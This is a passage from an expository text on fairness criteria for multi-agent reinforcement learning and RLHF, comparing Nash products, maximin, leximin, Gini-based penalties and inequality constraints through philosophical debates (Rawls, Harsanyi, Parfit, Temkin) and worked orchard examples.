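Moving from B to A in the orchard changes the returns by +87.5%, −25% and −62.5%, which add up to zero. The changes from B to C add up to about −29%, so B passes the test. Any allocation that passes also has the highest product, because if the ratios $R'_i/R_i$ average at most 1, their geometric mean is also at most 1. When the controller can randomise between options, any allocation with the highest product also passes the test.

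A small network shows how proportional fairness compares with maximizing the sum and with maximin. Two links each carry one unit of traffic. One long-distance user needs both links, and two other users each need a different one. The sum is highest when the long-distance user gets nothing and the others get 1 each, for a total of 2. Maximin gives all three users a half, for a total of 1.5. Proportional fairness, which maximizes the product, gives the long-distance user a third and the others two thirds each, for a total of about 1.67. The long-distance user gets less because each unit it sends displaces one unit from each of the others.

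Mandal and Gan prove that the policy with the highest Nash product gives each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the best maximin policy, and that no larger fraction can be guaranteed in general. The lower bound holds because, by Kelly's test, the ratios $R'_i/R_i$ add up to at most $n$, so none of them can exceed $n$. The same argument applies to any other policy the controller could have mixed in, so every agent gets at least $1/n$ of the most it could have had under any policy. Maximizing the sum doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the long-distance user shows.

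### Zero returns, negative returns and the baseline

The product only makes sense for positive returns. If one agent has 0, the product is 0 whatever the others have, so (0, 100, 100) ties with (0, 0, 0) and the Pareto principle fails. Negative returns can give absurd rankings, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The returns (−2, −3, 10) have a product of 60, while (2, 3, 5), which raises both agents with negative returns above zero, has a product of only 30. Negative returns are common in reinforcement learning, as in the earlier example of waiting at traffic lights, and the sum and the minimum can both be used with them.

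One quick fix is to add a constant to every return, but this can change the ranking of policies because the product depends on where zero lies. Adding 20 to each return in the orchard gives A a product of 33,350 and B a product of 32,256, so the choice switches to A. In general, the larger the constant, the closer the product comes to ranking policies by the sum.

Nash's own answer was to measure gains from the disagreement point, $R_i - d_i$, which means the designer has to say what each agent is entitled to start from. If all the baselines are zero, B has the largest product. But suppose agent 1 could collect 12 apples without any agreement, while the others could collect none. The product of gains is then $18 \times 9 \times 3 = 486$ for A and $4 \times 12 \times 8 = 384$ for B, and C is ruled out because it leaves agent 1 below its baseline. A is now chosen, and agent 1 gets 14 more apples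 than under B because of its strong fallback position. This is a plausible account of how a negotiation might end, but using it to judge what is good for the group requires a separate argument that the fallback position was fair.

Some applications have a natural baseline, such as what each agent received before the controller arrived. Where there is none, a designer can replace the power with an exponential and maximise $-\sum_i e^{-\kappa R_i}$ for some $\kappa > 0$. This function accepts negative returns, and adding a constant to every return doesn't affect its ranking. However, the ranking depends on the unit, so switching from apples to kilograms can change the choice unless the designer adjusts $\kappa$ to match.

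### Rawls and the least advantaged

Maximin ranks policies only by their lowest return. Its standing in moral philosophy comes from Rawls, whose "difference principle" permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. The people in *A Theory of Justice*, like Harsanyi's chooser, choose the principles of their society without knowing their place in it. But they refuse to assign probabilities without evidence, and they compare societies by the worst position in each.

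This looks like an argument from extreme caution, and Harsanyi (1975) attacked it as one in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Under the maximin rule, someone offered a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the excellent one because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that was. Harsanyi thought that following the rule amounts to behaving as if the worst possibility were nearly certain, which nothing could justify.

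Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that the maximin criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and set out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he later accepted that the rule could not establish the difference principle by itself. A society could guarantee basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and maximise average utility above that floor. Its worst position would be tolerable, so the choosers would have no reason to be as cautious as the maximin rule requires. A designer can copy this alternative by maximising the sum of returns subject to a minimum return for each agent. In the orchard, a floor of 5 apples would rule out A and select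 B.

Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that Rawls came to regard the difference principle as "essentially a principle of reciprocity", and his final case for it rests on this idea. Society starts from equality and lets the better off gain as long as the worst off gain too. It stops when the worst off have as much as any arrangement can give them, since beyond that point the better off can gain only at their expense. In the orchard, going from D to C benefits everybody. Going on to B gives agents 1 and 2 another 6 and 2 apples and takes 2 from agent 3. The total rises by 6, but agent 3 gets nothing in return for its loss. Rawls added that people who see a society sacrifice their interests in this way are likely to withdraw from public life. Learning agents don't become resentful, so that part of the argument applies only when the returns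 represent outcomes for people.

### Leximin and Hammond's equity axiom

Judged by the minimum alone, (4, 4, 4) and (4, 50, 50) are equally good, which violates the Pareto principle. Leximin fixes this by comparing the second lowest returns when the lowest are equal. Rawls also had a version of this rule, which Shenoy and Martin describe as society first maximising the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then that of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off.

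Leximin has an axiom of its own, due to the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose two policies give everyone except agents $i$ and $j$ the same returns, and agent $i$ is the worse off of the two under both. Hammond equity requires the policy that is better for agent $i$ to win:

$$R'_i < R_i < R_j < R'_j \;\Rightarrow\; W(R) > W(R').$$

The Pigou-Dalton principle covers only transfers in which nothing is lost. Under Hammond equity, as the economists Bosmans and Ooghe describe it, a transfer counts as an improvement however much is lost. For example, it would be an improvement to take 20 apples from agent 1 under policy A and give agent 3 only one of them. They credit Hammond with proving in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle and Hammond equity.

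The axiom mentions only two agents, but its effects spread. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that a rule of this sort for conflicts between two people settles conflicts among any number, provided that society's choice between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. We can watch this happen by starting from policy A and applying the axiom twice:

1. From (30, 9, 3) to (4, 9, 3.5), where agent 1 loses 26 apples and agent 3 gains half an apple.
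2. From (4, 9, 3.5) to (4, 3.9, 3.8), where agent 2 loses 5.1 apples and agent 3 gains 0.3.
3. From (4, 3.9, 3.8) to (4, 4, 4), which is better by the Pareto principle alone.

Each step counts as an improvement, so D must be better than A, even though D has 12 apples in total and A has 42. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call the thinking behind the axiom "extremist". They point out that leximin makes a rank, rather than a particular person, the dictator. The preference of whoever is worst off overrides those of all the others together, unless that person is indifferent.

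### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi's criticism of the difference principle itself focuses on this absolute priority. In one of his cases, a society that has met everyone's material needs can spend its leftover resources on advanced mathematics lessons for a person with exceptional talent and passion for the subject, or on training for a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle requires the training. Harsanyi adds that it would do so even if the money had to come from the education of any number of other people, because no loss to them, however large, could outweigh a tiny gain to the person who has least.

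Another of Harsanyi's cases is less convincing. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, as the less fortunate. But the healthy patient will die without the drug. If we count remaining years of life, treating the healthy patient gives something like (40, 0) and treating the cancer patient gives (0, 0.5). The lowest entry is 0 in both cases, so leximin compares the other entries and ranks treating the healthy patient higher. Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if the cancer patient's life as a whole has gone worse, so that this patient is still the worse off when the other one dies.

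Rawls replied that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of a society and not for doctors choosing between patients. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". A health service has to choose between giving priority to patients who would benefit most and to those who are most ill, and its choice affects hundreds of thousands of them. Harsanyi saw no reason for morality to change at some particular number of people.

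Rawls has a better reply, which is that he limited the principle's scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his "least advantaged" are the lowest income class among people who take a full part in economic cooperation. He left severe disabilities and health care to other principles. The difference principle therefore doesn't cover the shoelace case, though this leaves open what those other principles should be. These limits don't help a designer who has written $\min_i R_i$ into a training objective. That formula takes the minimum over individual agents, with none of Rawls's restrictions, so Harsanyi's objection applies fully to it.

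The objection doesn't apply to giving the worse off some extra weight. Suppose the training would raise one person from 10 to 10.1, and the lessons would raise the other from 50 to 70. The Nash product is 505 with the training and 700 with the lessons, and the lessons come out ahead for every $\alpha$ up to almost 3. Harsanyi himself accepted maximin as an approximation for some purposes, such as studies of income tax, where it needs less detailed information about people's utilities than the sum does.

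### How to choose alpha

Someone who rejects both the sum and the minimum has to choose a value of $\alpha$ between them, and Parfit accepts that the Priority View doesn't supply one. On this view, large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, but we have to judge how large is enough. Critics can fairly call this arbitrary, but the sum and the minimum are also choices of $\alpha$, so using one of them doesn't avoid the judgement.

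Each value of $\alpha$ implies an exchange rate between one agent's apples and another's. Under policy A, where agent 3 has 3 apples and agent 1 has 30, the rate is how many more apples agent 1 would need to get to match the value of one more apple for agent 3.

| $\alpha$ | Apples for agent 1 that match one apple for agent 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 3 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | no number is enough |

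In the last row, $\alpha = 2$ and welfare is $-\sum_i 1/R_i$. Giving agent 1 an unlimited supply of apples would raise welfare by at most 1/30, while agent 3's fourth apple raises it by 1/12. For every $\alpha$ above 1, there is a similar limit on how much one agent's gains can raise welfare. Harsanyi's complaint about maximin therefore applies in a weaker form well before the maximin limit, because at $\alpha = 2$ some small gains to a poor agent already outweigh any gain to a rich one, however large. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to keep $\alpha$ at or below 1.

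The axioms above can also fix $\alpha$. Harsanyi's premises lead to 0 if returns are the right utilities and count equally, the ratio condition leads to 1, and Hammond equity leads to the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Each of these excludes the formulas the others favour, so people who disagree about $\alpha$ will also disagree about which axioms to accept. A designer can still work out which policy wins over a range of values. In the orchard, B wins from about 0.46 to 4.8, so designers whose values of $\alpha$ differ by a factor of ten could still choose the same policy. With a finer choice of policies, the best one would shift gradually as $\alpha$ changed, and such agreement would be less likely.

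### Training agents on these objectives

For every welfare function in this family except the sum, how hard the controller is to train depends on whether it maximises the welfare of the agents' expected returns or the expected welfare of their actual returns.

The welfare of expected returns is the easier of the two to maximise. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The expected return of agent $i$ is $\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$, which is linear in $q$, and the possible values of $q$ form a convex set. To find the maximin policy, the controller maximises a number $z$ while keeping every agent's expected return at least $z$. This is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. For the Nash product, the controller maximises the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns. This sum is concave in $q$, so any local maximum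 is also a global maximum.

All of this assumes that the controller knows how the environment works. Mandal and Gan also study a controller that has to find out. Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, plans with whichever of them promises the highest welfare, and updates the set after each episode. They measure its regret, which is the total welfare lost over $T$ episodes compared with always using the best policy. With $n$ agents, $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret grows no faster than the following, up to logarithmic factors:

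$$\text{minimum: } H^2 S\sqrt{AT}, \qquad \text{Nash product: } n H^{n+1} S \sqrt{AT}.$$

In both cases the average loss per episode goes to zero as $T$ grows. The bound for the product is exponential in the number of agents, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Part of the difference comes from the units. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each return can be as high as $H$ and the product as high as $H^n$. If we divide each bound by the highest conceivable score, the bound for the product is worse by only a factor of $n$. But the best attainable product may be far below $H^n$. For example, if each of ten agents can get at most half of $H$, the product is less than a thousandth of $H^{10}$.

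Expected welfare is harder to maximize, even in a fully known environment without chance. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proves this by turning an allocation problem into a reinforcement learning problem. Each state presents one indivisible item, and each action gives that item to one of the users. A policy with nearly the highest Nash product would therefore allocate the items nearly optimally. Earlier work had shown that approximating the best allocation beyond some fixed accuracy is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists.

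The same paper proposes a practical method called Welfare Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, an estimate of the future return. Welfare Q-learning stores a vector instead, with one estimate per user. To pick an action, it adds each action's vector to the rewards the users have already received in the episode, then chooses the action whose total gives the highest welfare. It can therefore favour a user who has done badly so far. The learning process provably converges, and in two simulated environments it achieved a higher expected Nash product than optimising weighted sums of the users' rewards did. Convergence doesn't guarantee the best policy, which the hardness result shows is computationally hard to find in general.

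Some controllers can't choose the agents' actions. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study self-interested agents in games where one agent moves first and the others respond. In their simplest example, two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Whoever leads gets 2 and the other gets 1, so a permanent leader earns twice as much. Their mediator only decides who leads at each step, and it learns to do this so as to maximise the lower return. It also tracks what each agent has earned, so it can reward a leader who acted fairly by letting that agent lead again. Under certain conditions, the agents and the mediator provably converge to optimally fair policies.

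Language models raise the same problem when the people whose feedback trains them disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a model towards the ones they prefer. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups and three options. One group values the options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other at 0, ½ and 1. If the developer pools the comparisons, they cancel out and the options tie. The options also tie on total value, since each sums to 1. But if the developer learns each group's values separately, both the Nash product and the minimum are highest for the middle option.

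Zhong and colleagues work out how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one when the developer has only a limited set of comparisons. Their pessimistic method evaluates each policy by the lowest welfare that is plausible given the data, so it avoids options that look good only because they have rarely been compared. The guarantees cover the sum, the Nash product and the minimum. They require enough data about the relevant options, a record of which group made each comparison, and groups that report their preferences honestly.

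## Penalising inequality directly

The formulas in the alpha family give more weight to agents with less, but they never compare one agent with another. Egalitarians think this leaves out part of what is wrong with policy A. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin holds that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, the gap is bad in itself, even if it causes no envy or conflict.

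Temkin imagines a population in which some people are at level 20 and others at 10, and then their levels rise to 2,000 and 1,000. Everyone gains, so every formula in the alpha family counts the change as an improvement. Temkin accepts that many people would call the new situation better overall, but finds it hard to deny that the inequality is worse, because the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000.

Parfit has a test for whether someone holds the egalitarian view. Two equally large groups live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed, and neither knows the other exists. Either one group is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. The average is higher in the unequal case, and the inequality can't cause resentment or give one group power over the other. Anyone who prefers 140 for all because it is equal must think inequality is bad in itself. A prioritarian can also prefer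 140 for all without caring about equality, but in the alpha family this requires an $\alpha$ of about 1.2 or more.

Parfit also distinguishes egalitarians who think inequality makes an outcome worse from those who object only to wrongdoing in how the inequality came about, such as favouritism. A formula that uses only returns can express only the first view, because it penalises a gap equally whether somebody imposed it or it arose by luck.

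### The Gini coefficient

A designer who wants to penalise gaps has to measure them first. The usual index comes from the statistician Corrado Gini, who published it in 1912. It adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and divides by the number of agents times their total return:

$$G(R) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{N S}, \qquad S = \sum_i R_i .$$

Under policy A, the gaps are 21, 27 and 6, which add up to 54, so $G = 54/(3 \times 42) \approx 0.43$. Under B, they are 4, 8 and 4, so $G = 16/(3 \times 36) \approx 0.15$. If no return is negative, the index reaches its maximum of $(N-1)/N$, or two thirds for three agents, when one agent has everything. With negative returns, the total can be zero, which makes the index undefined.

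Dividing by the total makes the Gini coefficient a measure of relative inequality. Two people at 20 and 10 have a coefficient of 1/6, and so do two people at 2,000 and 1,000, so the coefficient does not reflect the change in inequality that Temkin thought hard to deny. Temkin favours adding up the undeserved gaps without dividing, as Gustafsson (2020) explains in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*. That sum reflects the change, but it also grows when a designer only changes the units from kilograms to grams.

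### Levelling down

Suppose policy B is in force and 4 of agent 1's apples burn, so the returns change from (16, 12, 8) to (12, 12, 8). The sum of the gaps falls from 16 to 8 and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.15 to 0.08, but no agent has gained anything. A controller that only minimised the coefficient would burn those apples on purpose, then burn 4 more from agent 1 and 4 from agent 2 to reach (8, 8, 8).

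Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then the fire was in one way a good thing, and many people find that absurd. In the version Temkin discusses, half of a population is blind, and blinding everyone else would make them all equal.

Temkin replies, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect but denies that anyone should bring it about, because it would be far worse in others. Other ideals also have terrible implications when pursued alone. Maximising utility, for example, would require torturing an innocent person if enough other people each gained a tiny amount.

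Critics can insist that the fire wasn't good in any respect, since it was good for nobody. Temkin thinks this relies on the principle that no outcome can be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone, and he rejects that principle. Suppose saints fare equally well in two outcomes, but sinners fare better in one of them. That outcome is worse for nobody, yet it seems less just. Temkin adds that prioritarians can't consistently rely on the principle either, because the extra weight they give to benefits for the worse off isn't an extra benefit for anyone.

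Parfit (2012) answered in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the objection doesn't need such a general principle. Someone can believe that deserved punishment is good even when it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in a misfortune that leaves everyone equally badly off. He also thought egalitarians couldn't answer the objection just by saying that levelling down is always worse overall, because a moral theory can reach the right verdicts and still be wrong about which facts count in an outcome's favour. He thought the objection had considerable force but wasn't decisive, because the egalitarian claim isn't absurd.

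Neither side wants the apples burned, so a designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. The welfare function only has to rank (16, 12, 8) above (12, 12, 8), and whether it does depends on how the designer combines the inequality penalty with the total return.

### Total return times equality

Amartya Sen proposed multiplying average income by $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, as Stark (2025) explains in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*. The planner in *The AI Economist* likewise maximises equality times productivity. For a fixed number of agents, multiplying the total instead of the average gives the same ranking.

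To see what the product rewards, sort the returns from lowest to highest, $R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(N)}$. In the sum of gaps, $R_{(k)}$ appears with a plus sign once for each of the $k-1$ agents below it, and with a minus sign once for each of the $N-k$ agents above it. The sum of gaps is therefore $\sum_k (2k-N-1)R_{(k)}$. Multiplying $G$ by the total cancels the total in its denominator, which leaves

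$$S(1-G) = S - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j| = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{2N-2k+1}{N}\, R_{(k)} .$$

For three agents, this is $\tfrac13\big(5R_{(1)} + 3R_{(2)} + R_{(3)}\big)$. So the product is a sum of the returns weighted by rank, with weights in the ratio 5:3:1 from the lowest return to the highest.

| Returns | Gini | Total × (1 − Gini), weights 5:3:1 | Same with rescaled Gini, weights 2:1:0 |
|---|---|---|---|
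| A (30, 9, 3) | 0.43 | 24.0 | 15 |
| B (16, 12, 8) | 0.15 | 30.7 | 28 |
| B after the fire (12, 12, 8) | 0.08 | 29.3 | 28 |
| C (10, 10, 10) | 0 | 30.0 | 30 |
| D (4, 4, 4) | 0 | 12.0 | 12 |

B wins narrowly over C, and the fire lowers the score. No amount of burning can raise it, because every weight is positive.

Designers can also choose the rank weights directly. Siddique and colleagues use this more general form, the generalised Gini welfare function, with positive weights that strictly decrease from the lowest return to the highest. The function satisfies the Pareto principle because the weights are positive, anonymity because the returns are sorted, and the strict version of Pigou-Dalton because the weights strictly decrease. Equal weights would give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest return would give maximin.

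Rank weights, unlike the alpha family, don't depend on the size of a lead. Under policy A, one apple for agent 3 is worth five for agent 1, and it would still be worth five if agent 1 had 3,000 apples. A stranger difference is that an agent whose return never changes can alter the choice between two policies. Suppose two agents can have either (4, 10) or (5, 8), and a third has the same return in both cases. With weights of 5:3:1, the result is as follows:

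| Third agent's return | Score with (4, 10) | Score with (5, 8) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22/3 | 23/3 | (5, 8) |
| 100 | 150/3 | 149/3 | (4, 10) |

When the third agent is the poorest, the other two have weights of 3 and 1, so it is worth taking 2 apples from the richer of them to give 1 to the poorer. When the third agent is the richest, their weights are 5 and 3, and the same trade is no longer worth making. Prioritarians will think this a mistake, since the trade doesn't change what the third agent has. An egalitarian can accept it, because the trade also changes the gaps between the third agent and the other two, which matter to egalitarians.

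Rank-weighted sums are fairly easy to optimise. A rank-weighted sum gives the largest weight to the smallest return, so it equals the lowest sum we can get by assigning the same weights to the agents in any order. A controller that maximises the welfare of expected returns can therefore use a linear programme, as with maximin. Siddique and colleagues show that the policies such a function selects are also best for some fixed weighting of the objectives, so a learner need only search policies of that kind. In the orchard, for example, B is best if agents 1, 2 and 3 have fixed weights of 1, 3 and 5.

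In general, this result requires a controller that can randomise. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Weighting the worse-off agent over the better-off one by 9:1 selects (4, 4), but no fixed weights on the two agents do. A coin flip between the other two options gives each agent an expected 5, which is better for both than (4, 4). Siddique and colleagues likewise find that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and that policies which keep track of past rewards can be fairer than those which don't.

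### How large the penalty can be

The plain Gini coefficient never reaches 1, so a designer may want to multiply it by $N/(N-1)$, which makes the maximum 1 for any number of agents. This rescaling makes the rank weights proportional to $N-k$, or 2:1:0 for three agents, so C now beats B in the orchard. The richest agent has zero weight, so the fire leaves B's score at 28, which violates the Pareto principle.

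We can find the general limit by giving the penalty a weight $\lambda$:

$$W_\lambda(R) = \bar R\,(1-\lambda G) = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(1-\lambda\,\frac{2k-N-1}{N}\Big)R_{(k)} .$$

The top return has the weight $1-\lambda(N-1)/N$, apart from the factor $1/N$. This is negative when

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{N-1},$$

and the formula then pays a controller to destroy part of the top return. The limit is 2 for two agents, 1.5 for three, and barely above 1 for a large group. The rescaled Gini coefficient sits exactly on it. With $\lambda = 2$ in the orchard, the fire raises B's score from 8.4 to 8.9.

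With a heavier penalty, a controller can raise the score by lowering the returns of more agents. If the controller takes the same small amount from each of the top $m$ of $N$ agents, the score rises whenever $\lambda > N/(N-m)$. At $\lambda = 1.25$, taking from the top tenth therefore raises the score, and at $\lambda = 2$, taking from any top group smaller than half the population does.

*Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off* (Ben Porath and Gilboa, 1994) gives axioms that support this kind of formula. If a policymaker ranks distributions of the same total income by the Gini index, the axioms extend that ranking to all distributions, as a linear combination of total income and the index. The policymaker still has to decide how much weight to give inequality.

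Parfit thought egalitarians have no principled way to decide this. He compared an outcome where everyone is at 150 with one where half the people are at some level $x$ and half are at 200, and suggested that the comparison would be hard to judge when $x$ is between about 120 and 150. Under the formula above, the two outcomes are equally good at $x = 120$ if $\lambda = 0.5$, at $x \approx 133$ if $\lambda = 1$, and at $x = 150$ if $\lambda = 2$. So in a large community, anyone who uses this formula and puts the break-even point much above 133 must also approve of burning the richest person's apples.

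Stark sees the matter the other way round. He finds it worrying that a rise in the top income always improves Sen's measure, and builds a measure that can penalise it. For two people with incomes $y_1 < y_2$, his formula is

$$(1-\beta)(y_1+y_2) - \beta\,\tfrac12(y_2-y_1),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the stress of having less than someone else. Above $\beta = 2/3$, a rise in the top income lowers welfare. This is the same limit as before, because $\beta = 2/3$ corresponds to $\lambda = \beta/(1-\beta) = 2$. Stark also proposes a logarithmic version, but it breaks down at perfect equality, where the stress is zero and has no logarithm.

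Stark's argument builds on Sen's suggestion that the poorer person in any comparison "can be thought to be suffering from some depression". If so, a rise in the top income harms someone, and opposing it isn't levelling down in Parfit's sense. But that harm should then be counted in the poorer person's own return, as it is for the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. A designer who includes it there and also subtracts a Gini penalty counts it twice, unless the penalty expresses Temkin's further claim that gaps are unfair. Only Temkin's claim could justify the penalty for agents whose rewards don't depend on what others have.

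### Sums of gaps, variance and constraints

Penalising Temkin's undivided sum of gaps can make levelling down count as an improvement when the group is large. Gustafsson imagines one person at level 2 and everyone else at 1. Bringing that person down to 1 loses one unit of well-being and removes $N-1$ gaps of one unit each. If each unit of gap carries a penalty of $c$, levelling down counts as an improvement whenever $c > 1/(N-1)$, which is 0.5 for three people but only 0.01 for 101. To avoid this in groups of every size, $c$ would have to be zero or arbitrarily close to it. Gustafsson points out that the Gini coefficient avoids the problem because it doesn't grow without limit as people join.

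*DECAF* (2025) trains a central controller that allocates resources among agents, and measures fairness as the negative of the variance of their resources at the end of an episode. The experiments vary the weight $\beta$ on fairness relative to the agents' total utility. In one variant, the controller keeps a utility model trained with no weight on fairness and learns only the fairness part.

If we score outcomes by the sum of returns minus $c$ times their variance, lowering the top return raises the score when that return exceeds the average by more than $N/(2c)$. With three agents and $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 15 apples. Agent 1 is 16 above the average under A and 4 above it under B, so burning some of its apples raises the score only under A. For any positive $c$, there are possible returns for which burning raises the score, whereas with a Gini penalty it never does if $\lambda$ is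 at most 1.

Some designers set a limit on inequality and maximise the total within it. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) does this with Jain's index,

$$F(w) = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of tasks that agent $i$ has completed. The index is 1 when all agents have done the same amount and $1/N$ when one agent has done everything. The agents must keep it above a chosen threshold. The workloads that pass form a convex set, which helps with optimisation.

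A constraint can reward waste even when the objective contains no penalty. In the orchard, Jain's index of the returns is 0.59 for A, 0.93 for B and 1 for C and D. A threshold of 0.95 therefore excludes A and B, and the best remaining policy is C, with 30 apples. But if the controller can burn 2 of agent 1's apples under B, the returns become (14, 12, 8), which just meets the threshold and beats C with a total of 34. If the constraint applies to workloads instead, a fast agent could raise the index by standing idle.

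### Which agents are disadvantaged

All these indices are anonymous. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues object in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026) that the indices therefore hide who is disadvantaged. They also object that an index can have nearly the same value when many agents are slightly off the average as when a few are very far from it, even though those few need much larger corrections.

Their alternative is the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, or MRE. The designer chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and ignores any agent whose return is within that fraction of the average. Every other agent has an excess, which is its distance from the edge of the tolerance band, above or below. The index measures how unevenly the agents share the total excess $E$:

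$$e_i = \max\big(0,\; |R_i-\bar R|-\tau\bar R\big), \qquad E=\sum_i e_i, \qquad H=\frac12\sum_i\Big|e_i-\frac{E}{N}\Big| .$$

With a tolerance of 25%, the band under policy A runs from 10.5 to 17.5 apples. The excesses are 12.5, 1.5 and 7.5, and $H$ is about 5.7. Under B, the excesses are 1, 0 and 1, and $H$ is about 0.7. The list of excesses shows which agents are outside the band, but $H$ is anonymous, like the Gini coefficient.

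The index $H$ measures how much excess would have to move for every agent to have the same excess, and agents with the same excess can still be far apart. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as the amount that must move from over-served to under-served agents to bring everyone back into the band. This interpretation fails in the orchard example, where agent 1 would have to give up 12.5 apples under A, more than twice $H$.

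Four agents with returns (0, 0, 2, 2) have an average return of 1, and with the same tolerance each agent is 0.75 outside the band. The excess is even, so $H = 0$, the same value as for complete equality. Moving one unit from agent 3 to agent 2 gives (0, 1, 1, 2). This is a Pigou-Dalton transfer, and it lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.375. But only agents 1 and 4 are now outside the band, so the excess is uneven and $H$ rises from 0 to 0.75.

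Nguyen and colleagues state as a proposition that such transfers never raise the index, and this example refutes it. Their reasoning covers transfers of excess that keep the total excess fixed, but moving returns can change that total, which here drops from 3 to 1.5. The index is also not convex in the returns, because (0, 1, 1, 2) scores above zero but is the average of (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 0, 2), which both score zero. With two agents, $H$ is always zero, even at (10, 0).

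The total excess $E$ would be a safer index, since an equalising transfer never increases it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the measure into parts above and below the average where direction matters, which also fixes the problem in the example.

Their training method doesn't depend on this particular index. It maximises the expected total return subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on the expected value of $H/N$. To enforce the limit, the method puts a price $\mu \ge 0$ on inequality and adjusts it every $K$ episodes:

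$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu+\eta\,(H/N-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agents exceed the limit and falls towards zero while they stay within it. During training, the method subtracts $\mu$ times an inequality cost from the learning signal. Agents trained separately each have their own cost, based on their own excess, while methods with a central evaluator can use $H$ as a cost for the whole team. A designer can therefore add the constraint to an existing training method without changing the agents' networks.

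Nguyen and colleagues tested the constraint in two games, with 100 runs per method. In Matthew Effect, ten agents chase three moving resources, and each capture makes an agent bigger and faster, so early luck compounds. They report that in this game the constraint gave lower MRE, a higher lowest return, and about the same or better total returns. In Job Scheduling, four agents share one server, and the table gives average results without and with the constraint. The base methods are existing ways of training multiple agents, and SOTO, the method of Zimmer and colleagues, comes in two versions.

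| Base method | Server use | Lowest agent's utility | MRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 17.6 → 10.5 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 10.9 → 7.4 |
| SOTO | 0.98 and 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 21.2 and 22.9 → 17.9 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 9.1 |

For COMA and FEN, the constraint cut MRE by 41% and 32% while reducing server use little or not at all, and the worst-off agent got slightly more. SOTO's MRE also fell, but its worst-off agent still got practically nothing. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the reductions in MRE as about 20% to 60%, but WQMIX's MRE rose about 180-fold. Without the constraint, WQMIX's agents left the server idle most of the time and had nearly equal utilities, much like policy D. With it, they used the server more than twice as much, but the worst-off agent's utility halved.

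The constraint doesn't guarantee that the lowest agent's utility will rise. If two of the four agents each used the server half the time and the other two never got a turn, all four would be equally far from the average. MRE would be zero, and the policy would satisfy any limit the designer chose.

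## Using several measures, or letting those affected choose

A policy that never gives two of four agents a turn can satisfy a limit on an inequality index, but anyone who also checked the lowest return would notice the problem. Some researchers therefore describe each outcome with several measures and let a person choose, or let the people affected vote, rather than fixing a formula in advance. Maximising the total under a limit on inequality also uses two measures, but it combines them by a rule fixed in advance.

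### Four measures for one group

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, this practice goes back largely to Perolat and colleagues, who described what happened in their apple game with four measures, averaged over episodes:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i$ | apples the group collects per step |
| Equality | $1-G$ | 1 when all agents collect the same number |
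| Sustainability | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i$ | the average step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | $N-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i b_i$ | the average number of agents in play |

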